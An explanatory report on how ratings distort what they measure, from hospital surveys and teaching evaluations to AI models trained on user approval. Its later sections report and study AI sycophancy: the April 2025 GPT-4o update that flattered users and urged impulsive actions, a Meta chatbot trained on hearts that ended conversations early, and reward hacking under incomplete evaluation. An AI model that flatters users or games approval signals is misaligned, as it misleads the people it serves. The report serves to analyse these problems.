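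## Repairs to distorted metrics, and how well they worked

The labour platform introduced private feedback to correct for inflated public ratings, but the private scores started to rise too once the platform announced that it would publish them. Other organisations have rewritten their questions, adjusted the scores, changed who runs the survey or stopped rewarding the result. These repairs address different failures. A better question won't stop a car salesperson from coaching buyers, and students answering even a perfectly run survey don't yet know how much they have learned. Organisations have seldom checked whether the failure they were trying to fix became less common.

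### Better questions and adjusted scores

When a rating was never a good guide to quality, the mildest repair is to ask people what they observed instead of how satisfied they were, as the CAHPS patient surveys do. This helps only partly, because disappointment can also affect answers about behaviour. In England, patients' answers about whether the doctor showed care and concern were more closely linked to antibiotic prescribing than their overall ratings were.

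CMS also adjusts HCAHPS scores for patient mix, the kinds of patients each hospital treats. Suppose that, given identical care, 75% of older patients and 65% of younger ones rate a hospital 9 or 10. A hospital where 80% of patients are older scores 73, and an equally good one where 40% are older scores 69. If CMS recalculates both scores as though 60% of patients were older, each hospital gets 71.

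The adjustment can also remove real differences in quality. CMS adjusts for how patients rate their own health, among other characteristics. If good care makes patients feel healthier, a good hospital loses some of the credit for it.

The way patients are surveyed affects their ratings even more than who they are. In *Effects of Survey Mode, Patient Mix, and Nonresponse on CAHPS Hospital Survey Scores*, Elliott, Zaslavsky and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned patients of 45 hospitals to answer by post, by phone or in other ways. Patients answered more favourably by phone, and on some questions the difference was large enough to move a hospital more than 30 percentiles up the ranking. This is a strong reason to adjust for survey mode, but it doesn't show that adjusted scores follow patients' health more closely.

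*Mitigating gender bias in student evaluations of teaching* (2019) reports a randomised experiment in four large university courses, two taught by men and two by women. Some students got the standard evaluation form and others got one with added wording intended to reduce gender bias. The female teachers received significantly higher ratings on the form with the added wording. The experiment only compared the two sets of ratings with each other, so we can't tell whether the new ones were a better guide to learning.

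### The Ryerson arbitration

Some universities have instead restricted what the ratings can be used for. The best-known case is Ryerson University in Toronto, now Toronto Metropolitan University. The university and its faculty association had been arguing about the ratings in contract talks since 2003, and the dispute led to a formal grievance in 2009 (Farr, 2018, *Arbitration decision on student evaluations of teaching applauded by faculty*). They took the question to an arbitrator, William Kaplan, who ruled in June 2018.

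Kaplan accepted evidence from two experts, Philip Stark and Richard Freishtat, according to *Significant arbitration decision on use of student questionnaires for teaching evaluation*, published by OCUFA, a confederation of Ontario faculty associations. The experts held that ratings reflect teachers' race, gender, accent and attractiveness, the grades students expect, and course features such as size. *Should student evaluations be used in tenure and promotion?* (2018), published by Goldblatt Partners, a law firm that has acted for the faculty association, describes this evidence as uncontested. The ruling is therefore a careful judgment about what follows if the critics are right, but the hearing did little to test their research.

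Kaplan also rejected averages. If half of a teacher's students give 1 out of 5 and half give 5, the average is 3, the same as for a teacher whose students all give 3. A committee looking at the averages would treat the two teachers as equals, although the first is failing half the class or has divided it for some other reason. The ruling requires response rates and frequency distributions, which show how many students gave each answer.

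Toronto Metropolitan University's *Arbitration award concerning Faculty Course Survey* (2018) describes the other changes. The university replaced the numerical scale with letters and deleted the question on whether "overall the faculty member was effective". Promotion committees had to learn about bias in ratings, and questionnaires about teachers without tenure went back to paper, except in online courses. Letters are a weak safeguard against averaging, since anyone can count an A as 5.

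The ruling still lets committees use the survey in tenure and promotion decisions as evidence of students' experience, such as whether the teacher was available, covered the syllabus and treated students respectfully. They must judge teaching effectiveness from peer assessments and a dossier of the teacher's work. Experience and effectiveness may be hard to separate in practice, because the university's guidance also lets committees use students' answers on whether assignments and materials improved their understanding, which is very close to effectiveness. The lecture experiments suggest that students can easily misjudge whether their understanding has improved.

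Toronto Metropolitan University's *Memorandum of Understanding*, part of its 2020–2023 agreement with faculty, records that the agreement had been amended to carry out two of the ruling's six main directions: the ban on using student surveys to measure teaching effectiveness and the end of online surveys for teachers without tenure. Work on the other four was continuing. Lorinc, writing for the Canadian Association of University Teachers, reports that the University of Lethbridge gives the ruling to new members of hiring and tenure committees as training material. The president of Lethbridge's faculty association says this "really changed the culture". This evidence does not show whether either university now promotes better teachers.

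### Oregon's new questionnaire

The University of Oregon replaced its questionnaire. According to SERC's *University of Oregon* (2025), an account from the university's side, faculty senators first worried that students were marking down teachers who enforced academic integrity rules, and then turned to research on bias. A study of Oregon's data found that women received lower ratings even though their students did better in later courses. The difference in ratings was fairly small, but big enough to matter when departments ranked teachers by their averages.

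The University of Oregon began using its new Student Experience Survey across the whole campus in autumn 2019. The university's *About the Student Experience Survey* explains that students mark each of ten features of a course, such as the feedback or the clarity of assignments, as beneficial to their learning, neutral or in need of improvement. They then choose the most helpful feature and the one that most needs work, and explain why. The university produces no numerical ratings to compare with departmental averages. Only the teacher sees the responses to another survey halfway through the term, and can use them to improve the course without any risk to promotion.

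In pilots, personal comments about the teacher fell from 21% of all comments to 1.5%. SERC says the comparison was between the same teachers giving the same courses. Under the old system, students were twice as likely to call a male teacher a "genius" as a female one. With the new survey, they used the word about 60% less, and equally often for men and women. These changes in what students write are worthwhile, but they don't establish that the survey is better at identifying good teaching.

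The main drawback was a lower response rate. The University of Oregon Senate's *Student Experience Survey Response Rate Report* (2021) compared the last two years of the old survey with the first two of the new one. Under the old system, teachers could read all of the students' comments, but promotion committees could read only the signed ones.

| | Old survey | New survey |
|---|---|---|
| Average response rate | 59.4% | 24.2% |
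| Enrolled students whose comments reached the teacher | 37.7% | 23.4% |
| Enrolled students whose comments reached evaluators | 16.7% | 23.4% |
| Words of comment per course available to the teacher | 613 | 413 |
| Words of comment per course available to evaluators | 325 | 413 |

Committees therefore got more to read, but teachers, whom the survey was meant to help improve, lost a third of their written feedback. The questions probably didn't cause the low response rate, since the pilots had a higher one than the old survey. At about the time of the launch, the university cut the period for answering from roughly 12 days to 5, doubled the number of surveys by adding one at midterm, and ended early access to grades for students who completed the survey, and then the pandemic began.

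In 2025 the University of Oregon brought back a grade incentive. Students who want their grades a day early now have to open the survey and either complete it or decline. The response rate rose from 26.1% in spring 2025 to 49.3% that autumn, according to *Student Experience Survey sees significant increase in response rates* in the student newspaper, The Daily Emerald. The university's *Faculty Focus Newsletter* reported in May 2026 that the rate reached 57% the following winter, so it has nearly returned to its old level. Some of the extra respondents may be answering mainly to see their grades, and perhaps with less thought.

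The University of Oregon also wanted committees to rely on more than student surveys. Evaluators had complained that reviews by colleagues were often "love letters" that rarely identified anything to improve, so in 2023 the university introduced recommendations and templates that ask reviewers for specific examples. Under its current standards, committees weigh surveys, peer reviews and teachers' own accounts to judge whether teaching is professional, inclusive, engaged and research-informed.

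Departments had until February 2026 to submit their versions of the promotion rules, according to the University of Oregon's *Teaching-Related Unit Policy Updates*, so it is too early to say much about the resulting promotions. But Oregon has already linked teachers to their students' performance in later courses, and it could use that link to check whether the teachers its committees now favour prepare students better than those who did well under the old ratings.

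### Peer review at Southern California

The University of Southern California relied more heavily on colleagues' judgments. Its provost, Michael Quick, initially barred departments from using student ratings as a primary measure in promotion decisions. After hearing from faculty, the university clarified the policy, and ratings kept a small role as evidence of student engagement, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Colleges Are Getting Smarter About Student Evaluations. Here’s How* (2019).

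USC's plan consists mostly of teachers reviewing a colleague's syllabus, assessments and classes. Bar-Cohen (2018) circulated the administration's explanation in *Teaching Evaluations Update*. Reviewers use the university's checklists to record whether a recommended practice was present, which leaves less room for personal liking than an overall verdict. USC also recommends two independent reviews of each teacher, and some of its schools considered using reviewers from outside the teacher's programme.

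A checklist is still a proxy, because a teacher can use every recommended practice badly. A teacher who knows when the observer is coming can also prepare a special class for the visit. Peer review also takes a lot of staff time. With 500 teachers, two reviewers each and three hours per review, a university would need 3,000 hours. Student questionnaires would still be useful, because students attend the whole course and know things a visitor can't see, such as whether the teacher usually turns up late or humiliates people who ask questions. USC's administration accepted this and kept student ratings partly to detect problem behaviour.

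When USC made the change, its administration claimed only "early empirical support" for peer review and said the effects needed further study. USC left each school to design its own system, so there was no single reform to evaluate. Its *Learning Experience Evaluation* still runs in 2026 as feedback for improving courses, and the USC Center for Excellence in Teaching's *Peer Review & Evaluation* offers the checklists. Neither reports whether students now learn more or whether the right teachers get promoted.

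Other universities are moving in the same direction before that evidence is available. California Polytechnic State University's *Resolution on Student Perceptions of Learning Experience* (June 2026) questions the validity of asking students whether the teacher and the course were "educationally effective", and favours asking about their experience instead.

### Weaker rewards and opposing measures

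If rewarding a rating makes the service worse, the simplest repair is to reward the rating less. Reichheld recommends this for frontline staff, and Oregon's midterm survey attaches no reward to ratings at all. But a weaker reward also gives people less reason to make real improvements, which ratings can encourage. At the University of Utah's health system, for example, publishing doctors' ratings seems to have led to better care.

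An organisation can instead drop only the question or type of visit that causes the problem, as Martinez's team proposed for respiratory infections. CMS dropped its pain questions and lost the national data on undertreated pain. No one has established whether the change reduced opioid prescribing.

Another option is to pair the rating with a measure that gets worse when people chase the rating. A telemedicine company could look at each doctor's stars alongside how often the doctor prescribes antibiotics for colds. In the ten-hour example, each hour moved from pleasing to real work lowered the worker's rating by one point and raised quality by one unit. If the employer pays $1 per rating point and $2 per unit of quality, the worker now earns more by doing more real work. A worker who does two hours of it earns $18 + $4, or $22, and one who does eight earns $12 + $16, or $28.

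But if the employer's quality measure detects only half of the real work, the $2 falls to $1 per hour and the advantage disappears. HVBP pairs patient experience with clinical results in this way, but its payments were too small to show whether the pairing prevented harm.

### Keeping staff away from the survey

CMS controls how hospitals run the survey to try to prevent the kind of manipulation common at car dealerships. An approved survey company usually contacts a random sample of discharged patients. Hospitals can't offer patients anything for answering, show them the questions in advance or ask for particular answers. CMS also inspects survey operations. Because the sample comes from a list of eligible discharges, an auditor can check whether anyone is missing.

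Random sampling controls who gets the survey but not who returns it, as Best Buy found when employees reminded only their happiest customers to complete it. A ban on discussing the survey also has a drawback, because if a car maker stopped dealers from asking buyers about problems, some buyers would be left with faults that the dealer would gladly have fixed.

CMS counts only the top answers, much like the scoring systems that car dealers often blame, which count anything less than the top answer as a failure. But one person's answer is worth far less to a nurse than to a car salesperson. In the earlier example, a percentage point on the overall rating was worth about $1,550 to the hospital. If 1,000 patients respond, one patient who gives a 9 instead of an 8 raises the hospital's share of top answers by a tenth of a percentage point, or about $155. No individual nurse receives that money,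 whereas the car salesperson could lose a $1,000 bonus over a single survey.

A car maker could therefore reduce the pressure by giving credit for "very satisfied" and paying in proportion to the score instead of setting a cut-off. To check whether this worked, it would have to ask buyers what the salesperson had said, as TrueDelta did in 2007, before and after the change. Scores alone wouldn't be enough, because they could fall from either less coaching or worse service.

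### Replacing opinions with outcomes

Reichheld's own answer to begging for high scores was to stop relying on surveys alone. In *Net Promoter 3.0* (2021), Reichheld, Darnell and Burns proposed "earned growth", which measures how much of a company's growth comes from returning customers and the people they refer. Suppose a company had revenue of $100 million last year. This year the same customers spend $95 million, new customers they referred spend $10 million, and new customers attracted by advertising and discounts spend $15 million. Total revenue has grown by 20%, but earned growth is only 95% + 10% − 100%, or 5%.

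A salesperson can't raise the $95 million by asking customers for a 10. But the company has to ask new customers why they came, so part of the measure is still a survey answer that staff could influence or record wrongly. Returning customers may also be trapped rather than satisfied, for instance if a gym makes it hard to cancel. The measure is slower than a survey, requires records of each customer's spending, and doesn't show why people left. It would work poorly for a car dealer, since most people go years between buying cars.

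Earned growth is one component of total growth, so the two will tend to rise together in the same year even if earned growth predicts nothing. A fair test would check whether earned growth predicts growth in later years better than NPS or a simple satisfaction question does.

Even death rates, which are among the most objective outcomes, can be gamed. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Suppose a surgeon has 90 patients with a 1% risk of dying and ten with a 10% risk, but the state's formula puts the risk for those ten at 5%. The formula predicts 1.4 deaths, but the surgeon should expect 1.9, which looks like poor surgery. The surgeon can bring both figures to 0.9 by refusing the ten sickest patients, without operating any better.

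Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared Medicare patients in these two states with patients elsewhere. They found that publication led doctors and hospitals to select healthier patients for surgery. Publication also improved the matching of patients to hospitals, but overall it led to higher spending and worse health, at least in the short run and especially for sicker patients. The published figures would not have shown this, because they covered only patients who had the operation.

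## AI systems trained on or ranked by user ratings

Developers can train an AI chatbot directly on user ratings, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely, regardless of why users rated them highly. The chatbot needs no motive for this to happen, whereas a surgeon has to decide to turn patients away to improve a published death rate. The best-documented worry is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

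### How ratings enter a model

A developer first trains a model to predict text, then to imitate sample answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), by the company behind ChatGPT, people or existing models write the samples. Ratings can enter after that:

1. Hired evaluators read two answers to the same request and choose the better one, usually following the developer's guidelines.
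2. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second AI model that scores answers. If answer A scores *d* points more than answer B, the predicted chance that an evaluator prefers A is 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ), which is 50% for equal scores and 73% for a one-point lead.
3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person rates anything at this step.
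4. Users click thumbs up or thumbs down, or leave a heart. The developer can train another reward model on these clicks and combine it with the first.
5. The developer gives a new version to a small group of users, in what is called an A/B test, and looks at their ratings and usage before deciding whether to release it.
6. Visitors to public leaderboards vote between answers from competing models.

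Hired evaluators supply comparisons of answers, while users supply clicks, A/B test results and leaderboard votes. Preference training is the part that changes the model. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that it made a model's wrong answers harder for evaluators to catch without making its answers more accurate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI noticed a problem by Sunday and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

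The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a modest change in weights could reverse which answer the training favours. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives them 4 and 9. If training adds 0.3 times the thumbs score to the primary score, the candid answer scores higher, by 9.2 to 8.7. If it adds 0.5 times the thumbs score, the flattering answer scores higher, by 10.5 to 10.

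OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The testers hadn't identified the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company released the new version because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on this problem because OpenAI's A/B tests measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of approval the company had just added to the training. A model trained to earn more approval should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved.

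The evidence on the cause is weaker. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. In its first account, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account includes a comparison of the update with an otherwise identical version trained without the thumbs signal, so how much the signal contributed is unknown.

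OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to its hands-on testers' judgments, and block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would let volunteers try some versions early. It did not promise to drop the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would give an answer a heart, or "Love" reaction. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot about a week later.

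The researchers then trained three versions of the same model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three also used reward models for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), both based on hired annotators' judgments. Meta randomly assigned users to a version and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
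| Hearts per 100,000 answers | about 100 | about 110 | about 128 |
| Change in hearts (95% interval) | | +9.7% (0.7% to 18.7%) | +28% (18.7% to 37.4%) |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The heart-trained versions were more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end conversations early. One responded to a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish.

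The chatbot's goodbyes resulted from confounding in its training data. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation that went well, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned this association, and the chatbot then produced goodbyes in conversations that users didn't want to end.

Only the weight on hearts differed, so this is good evidence that rewarding approval changed the chatbot's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about quality, because the helpfulness score predicts what hired annotators would prefer and so is also an approval metric. The experiment also included no version trained on a quality outcome, such as whether the user's problem got solved. Still, the 16% drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the gain of up to 28% came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". Users seldom leave a heart on a refusal,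 even when refusing is right, and safety scores also fell in both heart-trained versions.

Williams and colleagues found in 2024, using simulated users, that training on user feedback could produce models that manipulate susceptible people. Han and colleagues found nothing that serious with real users, though they mainly looked at tone, length and repeated phrases. They suggest counting a heart as a reward only when the answer also scores well on helpfulness, but they didn't test this.

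### Picking the best score on a leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, visitors type in a question, see two anonymous answers and choose the one they think is better. The site ranks models using the same kind of formula as the reward model above, so a win against a strong opponent counts for more than a win against a weak one.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million of these contests and 243 models. They found that the site let some developers test several unnamed versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 that Google tested in the same period.

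Submitting many versions of a model and keeping the best score can be worthwhile even if the versions are equally good, because scores vary by chance. To test this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a 95% interval of roughly 20 points either side, and four other models ranked between them. Those intervals imply a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score, on average, about 20 points above its true level. On the Arena's scale, a 20-point lead means winning only about 53% of the votes.

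Real versions also differ from each other. Two variants of another model, both candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. Some of that gap may be a real difference in how much voters liked them, in which case a developer that picks the winner is choosing the version that pleases voters most. It is unclear how much developers gain in practice. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. The researchers also couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they don't know how much Meta benefited.

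Publishing only the best score is close to manipulation, since it can raise a developer's ranking without improving any of its models. Developers can also train models specifically to do well on the Arena. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it performed little better on other tasks. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data.

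Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that the site showed its model too rarely. They therefore have an interest in the result, though this hardly affects the experiment with identical copies. The researchers want the Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions.

### How people rate sycophantic answers

Meta's hearts and the Arena's votes don't show whether people approve of an answer because it is sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two randomised experiments with 1,604 participants. The version published in *Science* under the same title (2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

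Eleven AI models responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being one of these posters and read a reply that either approved of their actions or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the other experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as justified for some participants and as unjustified for the rest. The table shows how much higher or lower the answers were, on seven-point scales, among participants who received sycophantic replies.

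| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, added in 2026 (801) | Own conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the AI's response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

In the imagined conflicts, people gave higher ratings to the answer that was wrong according to the Reddit verdict. The reply they read also affected their letters to the other person in the conflict. Among those who had read the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one.

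The experiment with real conflicts is harder to interpret, because nobody knew who had been in the wrong. The critical model criticized everyone, including people who had behaved well, who had good reason to rate it poorly. It may also have led some of them to make apologies they didn't owe. The experiment had no neutral group, because the researchers had found that readers often took neutral replies as approval.

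In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one AI model. One was told to put accuracy first, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth was an ordinary chatbot, included for comparison and given only the task. One group of 200 people used the model to discuss policy questions such as the four-day week, and another 198 used it to improve emails they had written.

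In a separate test, a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers. The accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. Yet participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, even though the finished emails were about equally good in all four groups. They didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. So candour may lower ratings more than extra flattery raises them, perhaps because an ordinary chatbot already flatters users enough. But each study had only about 50 people per version, too few to reliably detect a difference of half a standard deviation or less between the ordinary and sycophantic versions.

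### How much sycophancy comes from the ratings

Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that sycophancy was common in commercial chatbots, and that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer. Many researchers concluded that preference training was the main cause, but work from 2026 suggests it is one of several causes.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to compare the answers people chose with those they rejected in three collections of ratings. Each gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the chosen answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

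| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Actual users | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The researchers, who are mostly at Meta, conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreeing is appropriate. That fits the two collections of annotators' choices but fits the Arena data less well, because Arena users preferred agreement most strongly when they had made an invalid moral claim. This finding may rest on little more than 100 comparisons, and the collections contain different questions. Still, it is a reason not to assume that users' clicks are as safe to train on as hired evaluators' choices.

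In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. After learning to imitate sample answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Across nine comparisons, preference training raised the score in four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one.

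Earlier studies may have disagreed partly because they measured different behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained only to predict text already gave way to a wrong suggestion in the question, such as "I think the answer is B". But these models largely kept their answers when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every model with further training dropped correct answers more often than the model it came from. Further training includes imitating sample answers as well as preference training, so ratings may not be the cause.

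These results don't rule out that the kind of training OpenAI and Meta used increases sycophancy. Yang and colleagues tested three families of small models, and the training stages didn't include learning from live users' clicks. Ratings could also contribute indirectly, since a new model can learn sycophancy by imitating sample answers from models that have already had preference training.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against an AI judge whose instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than versions whose judge played those values down. Putting a description of the user before the question had a larger effect without any training, raising inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models.

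## How far the human precedents carry over to AI

What happened with ratings in hospitals, universities and car dealerships is evidence about AI only if the same causes are at work. The argument that they are has four premises:

1. People who rate a service see only part of its quality.
2. Producing the visible part alone is cheaper than producing both parts.
3. High ratings bring the producer a large reward.
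4. Nothing else keeps up the part that raters can't see.

If all four are true, the producer will neglect the hidden part, and quality will fall while ratings rise.

### How well the premises hold

Studies in medicine and teaching provide good evidence that raters miss part of quality. Patients with colds gave higher ratings when they got antibiotics, and students preferred polished lectures that taught them no more than unpolished ones. But ratings sometimes reflect quality that raters can't see. Patients taken by ambulance to better-rated hospitals were more likely to survive the year.

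The evidence for AI is also mixed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) tested public reward models, which are models of people's judgments, on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training.) For each question, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Because the scores come from reward models rather than directly from people, they can include additional errors.

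Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at people's actual choices and found that the two answers were equally agreeable in 40% of comparisons in one collection and 70% in another. But Chatbot Arena users leaned further towards the more agreeable answer when the user's claim had serious consequences, with a gap of 16.3 percentage points for high-stakes claims and 7.8 for low-stakes ones. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers leaned towards it less when the stakes were high, with a gap of 2.9 points compared with 12.5 for low-stakes claims.

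Whether pleasing people takes less effort than serving them well depends on the job. An actor pleased his audience with a lively lecture on a subject he knew nothing about, and telemedicine doctors saved about 20 seconds by prescribing an antibiotic. At the University of Utah's health system, though, doctors raised their ratings by spending more time with patients, and care seems to have improved. For a model, what matters is how easily training finds each behavior. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of long, confident answers that score well but are no more helpful. A model can sound confident about any question, including those it can't answer correctly.

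The reward for better ratings was small for hospitals, where Medicare's payments for a better score came to perhaps $25 per employee. It was much larger for car salespeople, who could lose a third of their earnings over poor ratings. The studies that followed students into later courses didn't test a reward. Ratings shape AI directly, because preference training changes the model in whatever direction raises the score.

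Even so, the effect can be small. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tested a chatbot called Starling on 100 poems. Its feedback became more positive 70% of the time when users said they liked a poem, and more negative 93% of the time when they said they disliked it. But most of this tendency was there before Starling was trained to score well on its reward model, and that training increased it only slightly.

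The last premise, that nothing else protects the quality raters can't see, is rarely true of people. Doctors have consciences and licences, and Medicare paid hospitals for clinical results as well as for ratings. AI developers also use several signals. If OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o is right, the model's primary reward signal had been protecting quality until the company accidentally weakened that signal.

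No human case combines all four premises with a measured fall in quality. The car dealers were strongly rewarded for high ratings, but they responded mostly by manipulating the survey and changed the service little. Meta's experiment with hearts is a closer match, although it measured helpfulness by predicting people's approval.

### Two arguments from economics

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of the contractor to AI. In their model, an AI system divides a fixed budget of effort between several aspects of quality, and evaluators measure only some of them. Each aspect has a true value to the developer, *w*, and each measured aspect also earns a reward, *r*. The system behaves as if the aspects had these values:

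measured aspect: *λ* × *r* + (1 − *λ*) × *w*

unmeasured aspect: (1 − *λ*) × *w*

Here *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how much the evaluation, rather than the developer's real aim, governs behaviour. Aspects the evaluation doesn't measure always count for too little, so they get too little effort.

Suppose there is one measured aspect and one unmeasured one, *w* and *r* are both 1, and *λ* is 0.5. The measured aspect then counts for 1 and the unmeasured one for 0.5. If quality on each aspect is the square root of the hours spent on it, the best split of ten hours is five and five, but the system spends eight on the measured aspect and two on the other. Quality on the unmeasured aspect falls by 37%, but total quality falls by only 5% because the extra hours improve the measured aspect.

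Wang and Huang call this kind of distortion inevitable, and most of their assumptions are hard to dispute, but they prove only that the result falls short of the ideal. When the evaluation has no influence (*λ* = 0), the system in their model pursues the developer's aims perfectly, which a real language model that has only learned to predict text doesn't do. So their proof can't show that training on ratings makes a language model worse than it was before.

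They also expect the problem to grow as AI systems use more tools, such as search engines and calendars, because any two tools can go wrong in combination. If every tool and every pair needs its own check, a system with 10 tools needs 55 checks and one with 20 needs 210. Evaluators who can run only three checks per tool would cover 55% of the checks needed for 10 tools, but only 29% for 20. This may be too pessimistic, since one test of whether the whole job got done can catch many kinds of failure.

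The economist Robin Hanson draws a more reassuring lesson from the same branch of economics. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* responds to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had argued that machine learning will make it much easier to pursue goals that are easy to measure. In Christiano's example, a campaigner can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but learning to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for her is harder because nobody can quickly check the result. Christiano imagined the gap between these two kinds of goals widening until, for instance, police forces reduced complaints while giving people a false sense of security. Campbell had described officers doing something similar with clearance rates.

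Hanson replies that the large literature on agents, people paid to act for others, doesn't find that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses still tend to be modest. He also finds it far from obvious that a child king would be worse off with cleverer ministers. He thinks people who believe AI is radically different bear the burden of argument.

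This is a good reason not to assume the harm must grow with the system's abilities. But most of these models also assume that the employer knows everything the agent could do, and very few have an employer who understands less than the agent. People who rate an AI's answers may often understand less than the AI does. Hanson was also arguing against predictions of a catastrophe in which people lose control of society. He accepts that hidden information and noisy measurement make agents harder to manage, so his argument doesn't rule out smaller failures like those in hospitals and universities.

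### What choosing by ratings does on its own

In Wang and Huang's model, the system shifts effort towards whatever earns approval. A developer can also use ratings just to choose among finished answers, much as a patient uses them to choose a doctor.

Suppose ratings have a correlation of 0.4 with quality and both follow a bell curve. The best-rated of 100 answers will, on average, have a rating 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but its quality will average 0.4 × 2.5, or 1.0 standard deviation above. The rating overstates how good the answer is, and about one in seven answers chosen this way will be worse than the average answer. A developer still does far better by choosing the best-rated answer than by choosing at random.

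The table shows what happens with more or fewer candidates, and with two other kinds of error. With "rare glitches", one answer in 1,000 has a quirk that adds a random amount between 50 and 5,000 standard deviations to its rating. "Reversed ratings" have a correlation of −0.3 with quality, about what Carrell and West found between teachers' ratings and their students' later results.

| Candidates | Winner's rating (no glitches) | Quality, ordinary errors | Quality, rare glitches | Quality, reversed ratings |
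|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.61 | −0.46 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.91 | −0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.30 | 0.48 | −0.97 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.54 | 0.00 | −1.16 |

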